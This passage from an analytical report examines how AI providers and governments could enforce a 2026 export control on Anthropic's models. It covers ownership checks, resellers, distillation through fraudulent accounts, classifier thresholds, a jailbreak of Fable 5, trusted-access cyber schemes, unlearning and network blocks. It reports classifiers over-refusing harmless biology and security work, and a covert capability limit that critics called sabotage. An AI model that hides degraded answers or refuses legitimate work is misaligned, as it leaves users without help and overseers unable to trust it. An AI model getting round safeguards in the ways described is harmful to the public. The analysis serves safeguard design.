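A provider without a check, as Anthropic was in June, can choose only between the options in the first and last rows. Shutting down then costs about one-sixtieth as much as staying open, and it remains cheaper at any fine above $4,900. With a good enough check, staying open costs less than shutting down. But a check that was right 98 per cent of the time would miss 4,000 foreign accounts and cost the provider about $1.2 billion, which is more than shutting down would cost.

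Criminal liability strengthens the effect, because executives will not risk prison for revenue. A government that wanted fewer wrongful blocks could punish only providers that screened carelessly, rather than every provider that let a prohibited user through. A provider that met the required standard would then gain nothing by turning away more customers.

### Who owns the customer

A provider can ask a business customer who owns it. Anthropic has restricted access based on ownership since September 2025. It already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from a region where it doesn't sell, wherever they operate. That includes any firm more than half owned, directly or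 indirectly, by companies with headquarters in such a region. Anthropic's stated reason was that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if the people who work there don't want to.

Checking ownership intrudes little on privacy, since most of the information concerns companies. But an executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). A provider can write such a rule into its terms in a day, but checking customers against it takes longer, because somebody has to trace each chain of owners through company registers, some of which are incomplete or closed to the public.

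Even with complete ownership records, a provider can misjudge who controls a customer. For example, a Chinese company might own 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company that owns 60 per cent of a German software firm. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company a 36 per cent interest in the German firm, which is below the limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, and through it the German firm, because it has a majority at each step. Anthropic's wording about control seems to cover this case, but a clerk or program that only multiplied percentages would wrongly approve the firm.

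Ownership is a reasonable basis for restricting organisations, but it is a poor guide to the nationality of their staff. An American-owned firm may employ engineers from anywhere, and a Chinese-owned factory in Texas may have an entirely American staff. Checking ownership also works only when companies apply under their own names.

### One account, many users

A hypothetical retailer in Chicago has a single contract with Anthropic. Its 5,000 employees use Claude at work, and a million customers use the shopping assistant on its website, which is built on Claude. Every night, an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of tasks without supervision) reconciles the stock records and emails a summary to a team in Bangalore. Anthropic may not know who any of these people are.

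The way the company divides responsibility for personal data reflects this. Under the older policy text that ConductAtlas preserves, the business customer, not Anthropic, decides how to handle users' data, for example when an employer provides Claude to its staff or an app runs on Claude in the background.

The retailer could probably screen its American staff, because US employers have to check that the people they hire may work in the country, and the paperwork records whether someone is a citizen or permanent resident. The retailer has no such record for shoppers. The agent that does the nightly job has no nationality, so a rule would have to specify whether it applied to the engineer who set the agent up, the company that runs it or the colleagues in Bangalore who read the summary.

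A provider can therefore apply a nationality rule to business users only by having its business customers enforce it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the June order, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. The provider could write the duty into its contracts, require customers to include a code for the individual user with every request, and audit a sample of customers. Renegotiating thousands of contracts would take months, and the provider would still be relying on what its customers told it.

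Some customers have a strong incentive to deceive the provider because they make their money reselling access. Developers in China call these resellers "transfer stations". A reseller forwards its customers' requests through accounts it holds abroad and passes the answers back, often at a tenth of the official price. The provider sees the reseller's IP address and account instead of the user's. Qian argues that every layer of control, from geoblocking to live selfies, has created a market for ways around it, and that a reseller whose account is closed can be running again within hours. Her evidence comes partly from informal conversations, so it is a better guide to how the market works than to its size.

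*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured part of the market by searching the published code of academic papers. Of 92 projects from two leading AI conferences that called language models over an API, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. By following those resellers' addresses through other code, the study identified 17 resellers that 187 papers had used. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17, and only one reseller had a valid company registration. Most of the researchers behind the papers worked in places such as China where providers restrict access. These researchers published their code, and people trying to hide their use would be much harder to count.

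Some of the resellers' customers were probably getting a weaker model than the one advertised, which is a reason not to treat every customer as someone who has reached the restricted model. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested 24 services that three of the resellers sold under the names of particular models, and 46 per cent failed a test of whether the answers came from the named model. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official API, while services the resellers sold under its name scored about 37 per cent.

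Anthropic's figures on fraud concern distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. In June, Freifeld (2026) reported a larger accusation in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic had told two US senators in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba gathered 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

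The Alibaba figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day over 45 days. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so looking at one account at a time would have shown little. Anthropic found the February campaigns by comparing accounts, which revealed identical patterns of requests, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also matched technical details to the public profiles of staff at the firms. This method doesn't require checking passports, and it can identify an organisation hiding behind thousands of names. But it requires traffic to analyse, so it starts only after barred users have gained access. The figures also cover only what Anthropic noticed, and the company, which favours stricter export controls on China, has an interest in the problem looking large.

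### Approved organisations

With an allow-list, the provider doesn't have to identify barred users. The provider or the government vets each organisation once, and its staff then use credentials tied to that approval. Ordinary users don't have to submit documents. But anyone not on the list is denied access, which particularly hurts small firms, independent researchers and foreign organisations unfamiliar to US officials.

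A provider can quickly check users against an approved list, but drawing up the list takes longer. Commerce took two weeks to approve the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Approval also depends on judgment. Anthropic had accepted the South Korean telecommunications firm whose alleged ties to China worried US officials. A list offers little protection if it is easy to join. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups in early 2026 because fraudsters most often exploited those routes.

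Screening by legal status works in the separate cloud regions that Amazon and Microsoft run for the US government and its contractors. US citizens operate Amazon's version, AWS GovCloud (US), from data centres in the United States. Amazon screens customers before admitting them, and the main account holder must be a US person, such as a citizen or permanent resident. The customer then decides which of its own people get a login and is responsible for their legal status. Some Claude models have been available there through Amazon Bedrock, so it is possible to host an advanced model under such rules.

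This is feasible partly because the customers are organisations with contracts, and there are far fewer of them than there are users of a public chatbot. Many are defence contractors that handle technical data they cannot legally show to foreign persons, so they were screening their staff long before they moved to the cloud. They accept delay and extra expense because they cannot do this work on an ordinary service. Amazon also built the region and its separate accounts in advance, so it did not have to identify eligible people among existing users at short notice.

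Most of Fable's public users have no employer to vouch for them in this way. Even in GovCloud, Amazon might not notice if a contractor gave a login to an ineligible employee. Amazon relies on the contractor to prevent this, and the contractor could lose government work if it doesn't.

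## Can a provider block some uses and leave the rest open?

A provider can judge each request by its content instead of checking who its customers are. With Anthropic's Fable 5, anyone may use the model without proving their nationality, but questions about hacking or biology may go to a weaker model. Judging by content is difficult because people can ask the same question for good or bad purposes. A programmer who wants to repair a system may ask how an attacker could break into it, and the maker of a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

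### How a classifier draws the line

Anthropic has described how it builds the classifier that screens biology questions. Staff first write a "constitution", a set of rules about which topics to block and which to allow, and ask experts inside and outside the company to comment on it. They then train the classifier on examples that follow the rules and check that it still catches dangerous requests.

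A classifier usually gives each request a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and the operator chooses the score at which blocking starts. Suppose a service receives 100,000 questions about computer security, 100 of which are harmful. With invented but plausible figures, three possible thresholds might work out like this:

| Block scores above | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
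|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 1 | 15,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 stops four more harmful requests but also blocks 12,000 more harmless ones, or 3,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. Blocking that many could be justified if the four requests concern a biological weapon but excessive if they concern spam.

Anthropic's "safety margin" amounts to choosing a row near the bottom of such a table. Its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They are also meant to block a margin of probably harmless requests around these, so if the margin is wide, a user can get past the classifier and still obtain nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets the user into the margin, narrow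 if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them.

An operator can probably change a classifier's threshold very quickly, since it is only a setting. Getting the classifier to block fewer good requests and also allow fewer bad ones requires retraining it.

A government could write the rules and train its own classifier, and its weapons specialists may know better than the company which details are dangerous. But it could not run the classifier on the encrypted traffic between users and the company, so the company would have to install it. An official outside the company also could not see the classifier's scores or know what threshold was in use that day.

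### One model with two sets of safeguards

Classifiers of this kind separate the public Fable 5 from the restricted Mythos 5, which has the same weights. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic gave Fable classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, but left the cybersecurity block off Mythos. It also planned a version for selected biologists with the biology block off and the cybersecurity block on. Because the classifiers are not part of the weights, the host can switch each one on or off for each group of customers without changing the model.

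When a classifier flagged a request to Fable, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and told the user. Anthropic preferred this to a refusal because Opus is still good enough for most purposes. In its early data, fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a fallback. Anthropic said that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in the rest.

Security specialists fared worse than that average suggests. One practitioner, quoted by SecurityBrief, described Anthropic's figure as a "roughly 5% false-positive rate" and reported many more false alarms in testing, where routine terms from defensive work often triggered the fallback. A false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a classifier blocks, whereas Anthropic's figure is the share of all sessions with any fallback, including justified ones. Most sessions had nothing to do with security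 or biology, so the false-positive rate could be close to zero for a novelist and very high for a security engineer.

Independent benchmarks show the same concentration. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once letting Opus 4.8 answer the blocked questions and once counting every block as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered Fable's score on Vals' overall index only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent and Fable's rank from second to 94th. The difference of almost 38 points comes from blocked questions that Opus answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least that share of the test. Most were presumably ordinary exam questions in chemistry and biology. Vals also found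 that Fable refused nearly all questions in biology and cybersecurity.

Fallback reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6 per cent of those where Opus took over, though the two groups of tasks may not have been equally hard. Opus alone scored 15.8 per cent. API customers got a fallback only if they had enabled it. Otherwise, a blocked request failed. For a hospital's software, a failed request in the middle of a job could be worse than a weaker answer.

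Anthropic also tried a limit that users could not see. It disclosed in Fable's system card, the long safety document published with the model, that Fable would give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development. The possible methods, listed in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), were altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs, or adding a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers accused the company of secret sabotage, and that within a day of the launch it agreed to make the limit visible.

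A hidden limit might appeal to a security agency because a target who doesn't notice it has no reason to look for a way round it. But honest customers can't tell when an answer is deliberately bad, and a regulator can't easily confirm that the limit works or that the company applies it only where it said it would. In this case, the public learned of the limit because Anthropic disclosed it in writing.

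### The June fix

The export controls of 12 June restricted who could have access rather than what they could use it for, so no classifier could have satisfied them. But the classifier that Anthropic trained against the Amazon researchers' jailbreak helped to end the controls. Anthropic says that in the few cases where the jailbreak still works, Fable may give too little information to help an attacker.

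The classifier's block rate of over 99 per cent is a good result, but the test was narrow. A classifier should do well against a known technique it was trained on, and the result is weak evidence of how it would handle techniques that nobody has reported. Even a 1 per cent failure rate can matter when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Hosts therefore need to screen single requests, watch for repeated attempts and close the accounts that make them.

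Anthropic did not say how many extra false alarms the fix caused in ordinary coding, so outsiders cannot work out how many programmers it affected.

How much the fix had to achieve depends on how serious the original failure was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround had opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If so, it was close to a universal jailbreak of Fable, and blocking one technique would have been an inadequate fix. Anthropic's finding that much weaker models could reproduce the results suggests a minor jailbreak, and a targeted classifier is a reasonable fix for that.

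According to Anthropic, CAISI judged Fable's safeguards favourably, but that verdict covers the versions before and after the fix together, so readers cannot tell from it how much the new classifier helped. Anthropic does not describe what the testers tried, how long they had or how often they succeeded, and CAISI does not appear to have published its own report.

Anthropic published more about the tests before launch. An outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another tester found that Fable complied with none of its single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Both results are less reassuring because Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief session. Skilled testers who try a new approach can get further than those who rely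 on known jailbreaks.

Testing is the part of this work that a government can come closest to doing without the developer. Officials can open an ordinary account and try to misuse the public product, unless the provider bans them for it. But they need the developer's help to test a model before release or with its safeguards off, and testing with the safeguards off is the only way to learn what they block. For example, OpenAI gave CAISI and the British institute access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted security specialists, so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

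There is also no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, so officials have to decide case by case when to intervene. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a user can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The June bypass would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right.

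### Loosening the filters

At launch Anthropic blocked almost all biology on Fable because it had no classifier that could reliably separate the dangerous part. It said waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. On 7 August it released a retrained classifier that, in its own testing, cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Fable could then help users with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and doctors with more clinical tasks. The classifier still diverted virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers gained little. Rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier had taken several weeks.

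Anthropic then relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of its programming tool about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from these safeguards. Part of the drop came from newly allowing the public to use Fable to find software vulnerabilities, rather than from a more accurate classifier. Anthropic still diverted requests to write exploits, to run penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) or to look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

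In June, the Amazon researchers had mostly got Fable to find vulnerabilities. Within three months, Anthropic went from building a classifier to block that behaviour to permitting much of it. The company may have learned that the work was mostly defensive, as the security specialists who opposed the controls had argued. But a provider can change what such a filter blocks whenever it likes, so a government that relies on one may find that results from testing the safeguards in July no longer apply in September.

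### Access for security specialists

A filter that applies to every user withholds the answers that a bank's security team needs. Many cyber defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both respond by vetting specialists and loosening the limits for those they approve, which combines a restriction on uses with an allow-list.

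OpenAI started its scheme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By May it had three levels of access to GPT-5.5, and *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the answers given at each level. When asked for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability, the ordinary model refused and offered safer help, while the version for vetted defenders wrote it. Only the most permissive model would try the demonstration against a live system; the version for vetted defenders refused. In August OpenAI reorganised the levels for its newer models under the name Daybreak. Anthropic's scheme had a single level until October, when Anthropic introduced the three levels described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

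| Level | Who can apply | Main work allowed | What the provider changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Loosens the safeguards |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Loosens them further |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | High-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids | Loosens them furthest, after a review with the US government |
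| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Finding vulnerabilities, incident response, malware analysis | Removes the outer filters |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Confirming exploits, advanced vulnerability research | Supplies a separately trained model |

Vetting takes longer for more dangerous access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has made Red Team decisions slower. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Anthropic checks identities and asks penetration-testing firms for evidence such as an industry accreditation or credit for finding a published vulnerability. OpenAI also checks identities, monitors use and makes members attest to what they will do. Anthropic bans some activities at every access level, including extortion and mass destruction of data, so even approved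 users don't get an unfiltered model.

These requirements favour established firms. Independent researchers can get only Anthropic's lowest level, and a small testing company without an accreditation must show a year-old business registration, certified staff and a recent client report or reference. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Foreign applicants may face a further obstacle, because the possible grounds for refusal in an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* include the legal environment an organisation works in and "the risk that access could be compelled", presumably by another government. So even when a provider restricts uses rather than locations, an applicant's location can still affect whether it gets an exemption.

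A government can do some of this vetting better than a company. It may have intelligence about an applicant, and it knows who runs its power stations. It can give the provider a list of approved users, but only the provider can loosen the safeguards for them and watch what they do afterwards.

Anthropic also gives customers some of Mythos's benefits without access to the model. Since August, its Claude Security product has used Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and return a description of each vulnerability with a suggested repair. Customers never prompt Mythos themselves, so they have little opportunity to steer it towards an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) adds that partners are building Mythos 5 into their own products in the same way. This restricts use more tightly than a classifier does, because it permits a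 few known tasks instead of trying to recognise every bad one, but it is much less useful to anyone whose problem doesn't fit the product. A list of vulnerabilities can still help an attacker who has somebody else's code, so the scans are meant for code the customer owns.

### Limits inside the weights

All of these filters leave a dangerous ability in the model and are meant to keep people from reaching it. A developer can also change the model itself by training it to refuse dangerous requests, training it to forget dangerous material, or leaving that material out of its training data.

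*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, August 2026) reports how OpenAI's models responded to advanced requests, such as ones for chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 per cent of them with its outer filters on and 2.0 per cent with the filters off under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further, completed 95.0 per cent. Nearly all of Sol's refusals of these requests therefore came from its training rather than its filters. OpenAI deliberately chose extreme requests, so Daybreak Blue may still help a great deal with everyday defensive work.

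Fable has some trained refusals too, but Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos depends on the filters. Anthropic's design is more flexible because the company can approve a customer and loosen the filters without making another model. OpenAI had to train a separate model before it could offer Red, but its ordinary model still has a second barrier if the outer one fails.

Training a model to refuse a task doesn't remove its ability to do it. On one standard test of exploit writing, Sol solved tasks more efficiently than GPT-5.6-Cyber, even though Cyber was the model trained for such work. OpenAI similarly described the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not more capable.

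In unlearning, a developer tries to remove the skill itself by training a finished model further so that it performs badly on a chosen subject but keeps its other abilities. The results so far tend to be shallow. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that as few as 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods, which suggests that the knowledge was suppressed rather than erased. This is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain. It matters less for a hosted model, because users normally cannot change the weights.

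Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology before training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no measured loss elsewhere. The effect also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier methods withstood. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a search engine could give a filtered model some of what it lacks. The models were also far smaller than Fable, and a larger one might infer more of the missing material from the remaining text.

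Filtering training data would probably work less well for cybersecurity than for biology. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good programming assistant. But finding a security hole takes much the same knowledge as fixing a bug, and a model trained without any insecure code would be worse at writing safe code.

Filtering also removes the ability for everyone, including the vaccine researchers and government laboratories that a targeted restriction is supposed to spare. To serve them, a developer would have to train a second model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, tests a method that might make this unnecessary. During training, it directs what the model learns about a chosen subject into a separate set of weights, which the developer can later delete. In principle, one training run could then produce a complete model for approved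 users and a reduced one for everybody else, much like Mythos and Fable, except that the two would differ in their weights. One experiment removed biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as restoring it after a common unlearning method. The experiments used small models, so whether the method works on frontier models is an open question.

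None of these methods is fast enough to comply with an order that takes effect on a Friday evening. Training a leading model takes months, so filtering the data can only protect the next model. Unlearning is faster, but the developer still has to prepare the material, retrain the model, and test that the ability is gone and nothing else has broken. Even the June classifier, a much smaller system aimed at one known technique, took about two weeks with a team already in place.

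Within hours, a provider can take only cruder measures. It can switch the model off, lower the threshold at which its safeguards intervene, or send all requests on a subject to an older model, as Anthropic did with biology at launch. If the June order had named a dangerous use instead of a class of people, the last two options would have remained open. Biologists or security engineers would have lost the best model for a while, but everyone else could have kept using it.

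Governments have even less influence over training than over filters. Officials can advise a developer on which material is dangerous, and may know of hazards that the developer doesn't. But they cannot retrain a model without its weights, and by the time they become alarmed about a product, the developer has long since chosen the training data.

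## What can a government do without the developer?

Without the developer's help, a government can still act on the networks that carry requests to the model, the stores that distribute its apps, the people who resell accounts, and the data centres and chips that run it. The government could also try to run the model itself. Most of these measures cut off many more people than the government is worried about, and nearly all of them need another company to cooperate instead of the developer.

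The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | How finely it can aim | Speed | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network block | People in the country who don't use a VPN | A whole site | Hours to days | Internet providers |
| App-store removal | People who haven't installed the app yet | One app | Days | Apple and Google |
| Prosecuting resellers | Sellers within reach of the police | One seller | Months | Payment and shopping platforms |
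| Order to a cloud company | Whoever uses that company's servers | One customer in some cases, a whole developer in others | Hours to days | The cloud company |
| Chip controls | Firms that need hundreds of chips or more | Companies, by headquarters | Months to years | Chip makers and data centres |
| Taking over a model | Users of the state's own copy | Any rule the state can check | Probably months | The developer's engineers, in practice |
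| Rules on using open-weight models | Firms the government buys from or regulates | One sector or type of contract | Months | The firms that use the models |

### Blocking a service

A government can order internet providers to block a site. Because the traffic is encrypted, they have to block the whole site for everybody in the country. The order also applies only to providers in that country. Italy can block an American model for people in Italy, but the US government cannot order Italian providers to block it. The US government therefore could not have used a network block to enforce the June order, which covered foreigners all over the world.

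In the best-studied case, the 2023 ban on ChatGPT, Italy acted quickly and got much of what it wanted, but OpenAI did the blocking. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI itself then cut off access from Italy, so the ban wasn't really a network block, and snewsonline describes it as OpenAI's own geoblock. The company restored the service four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the authority.

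Many Italians looked for a way round the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries chosen to resemble it before the ban. Google searches about VPNs rose significantly in Italy, as did the use of Tor, software that hides where a connection comes from. The VPN company AtlasVPN counted an average of 4,213 daily installations of the ten leading VPN apps in Italy during March, and five times as many on 1 April, according to snewsonline. Over the first four days, its figures add up to about 49,000 more installations than usual. AtlasVPN had an interest in publicising the rise, and some of the people who installed the apps may never have used ChatGPT, but the count also leaves out everyone who already had a VPN.

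Kreitmeir and Raschky also studied the ban's effect on work, using the public activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, France and Austria on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They report that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered. They measured output by releases, the finished versions of software that developers publish for others to install. On a typical day, about 2.4 per cent of developers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity did not change systematically, and developers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

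The fall in releases might be partly due to chance. The study ran eight tests, covering four measures of activity in two groups of developers, and only one found a significant effect over those two days. If the ban had done nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34 per cent. The measures overlap, so the real chance is probably lower, and the study does name releases as its preferred measure. Still, there is stronger evidence that people tried to evade the ban than that it hurt their work.

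DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was less cooperative when the Garante questioned it in January 2025. It replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

Removing an app from a store stops new installations from that store. It does not delete the app from phones that already have it or shut down the website, and owners of Android phones can install apps from elsewhere. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models, so other companies could offer the same models from their own servers. A privacy regulator would be satisfied if those companies handled personal data properly, but removing the app would do almost nothing for a government that objected to the model's abilities.

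### Grok

In January 2026, several governments and a company restricted Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, at almost the same time. Users can reach Grok through its own app and website or inside the social network X. People were using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. X first limited image generation and editing to paying users, but regulators in Indonesia and Malaysia said existing controls were not preventing the fakes, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026).

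Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. According to a commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, Malaysia had already warned the company, whose safeguards relied largely on users reporting images after they were made. The Philippines then blocked Grok too. All three governments were worried about one function, but they blocked the whole chatbot, including for people who used it to translate a letter or fix a spreadsheet.

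X could restrict Grok more narrowly than an internet provider could. Within days of the first block, X announced that it would geoblock the creation of images of real people "in bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" wherever such images were illegal, as quoted in Misbar's *Indonesia and Malaysia Ban X’s Grok After Backlash Over Creating Undressed Images* (2026). Users in those countries would still be able to use Grok for everything else. An internet provider could not have done this, because it cannot read users' requests. Because Grok is part of X, a provider also has to block the entire social network to remove the chatbot, unless X serves it from a separate address.

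The company's geoblock also has weaknesses. X decided which countries' laws prohibited the images, and users could presumably get round the block with a VPN, as they could with a national block. Neither block protects a woman in Jakarta from somebody in another country who makes a fake image of her and posts it where her neighbours can see it. To prevent that, X would have to switch the function off everywhere. In its statement, X also described what it had installed but gave no measure of how well it worked.

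The blocks seem to have given the governments some leverage. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks. Indonesia restored it after about three weeks, once X had committed in writing to specific steps to prevent abuse. A ministry official quoted by APSN (2026) said that officials would keep checking the new measures. According to ContentAsia, all three countries lifted their blocks after X agreed to safety measures. Regulators in Europe and elsewhere were pressing the company at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the Asian blocks contributed. When the blocks ended, X was still running the controls, and the governments were inspecting them.

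### Going after resellers

Resellers get around both national blocks and providers' geoblocks by passing their customers' requests through accounts held abroad. A government can pursue these resellers directly. They have to advertise, so the police can find them where customers do. They also have to take payment, so a payment company can identify them or freeze their money. A prosecution affects only one seller and that seller's customers.

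The state that wants the restriction often lacks the power to enforce it itself. When the United States wants to keep Claude from users in China, American police cannot reach most of the sellers or their customers. Chinese police could reach many of them, and China has its own reasons to act, because it requires companies to register AI services before offering them to the public. But China would be enforcing its own choice of which models its residents may use, which might differ from Washington's. For example, it could stop the sale of chatbot access to the public but let a state laboratory keep its access.

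Resellers are also easy to replace, because a new one needs little more than accounts and a rented server. Arresting one would deter some others and probably raise prices, but it would do less to stop a determined laboratory, which can open its own accounts.

### What a cloud company can see and switch off

A cloud company can do the most when it runs the model service itself, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock. Amazon holds the customers' accounts and knows which models they use, so it could withdraw one model from one customer without involving Anthropic's engineers. A government that trusted Amazon more than Anthropic could ask Amazon to do this. But the restriction would only cover customers who bought through Amazon, and anyone Amazon cut off could apply to Anthropic or another cloud company instead.

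The cloud company has far less information and control when it only rents machines to a developer. It knows how many chips the developer is using, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It doesn't normally monitor what the developer's software is doing, and it has no list of the developer's users. It can turn the machines off, but that cuts off everyone the developer serves from those machines. An official who wants to exclude foreign users would get the same result as in the June shutdown, only through a different company.

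*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to verify who their customers are, as banks must. The companies would also have to keep records, report customers who matched a high-risk profile the government drew up, and refuse those the government barred. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify customers before renting them advanced AI chips.

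The duty would apply above a threshold, measured in the total number of calculations a customer runs. Cloud companies can work this out from the bill. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and each chip can do 10^15 calculations a second. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the customer can run at most 720,000 × 3,600 × 10^15, or about 2.6 × 10^24, calculations. The company doesn't have to look at the customer's data for this, which is why Egan and Heim argue that the scheme need not reduce customers' privacy.

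They prefer this to controlling chips alone because a cloud company can suspend a customer at any time, whereas nobody can take back an exported chip. They also oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers, expecting it to take business from American cloud companies and push Chinese firms to build their own supply.

The scheme would do little to restrict access to a finished model. Egan and Heim designed it to find companies that are training powerful new models, and they explicitly exclude the computing power needed to run them. A customer's bill also doesn't show what the calculations were for, so a drug company simulating proteins could look like an AI laboratory. A customer could stay below the threshold by dividing the work among several cloud companies, which would notice only if they compared records.

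An order to a cloud company also depends on that company's cooperation, and the company has its own interests. Amazon supplied the warning that led to the June order, but it is a large investor in Anthropic and earns money from selling Claude. It might willingly report a jailbreak but still resist an order to disconnect Anthropic's servers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, so removing it from every cloud would require at least three companies to comply.

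### The rule on remote access to chips

The United States now applies part of this idea to data centres abroad. For years it had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to a 2009 official opinion that export controls did not cover renting out computing power over a network.

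A new rule narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026 by regulating the chips in the data centre rather than the rental itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Exporters and data centres therefore have to find out who their customers are and who owns them.

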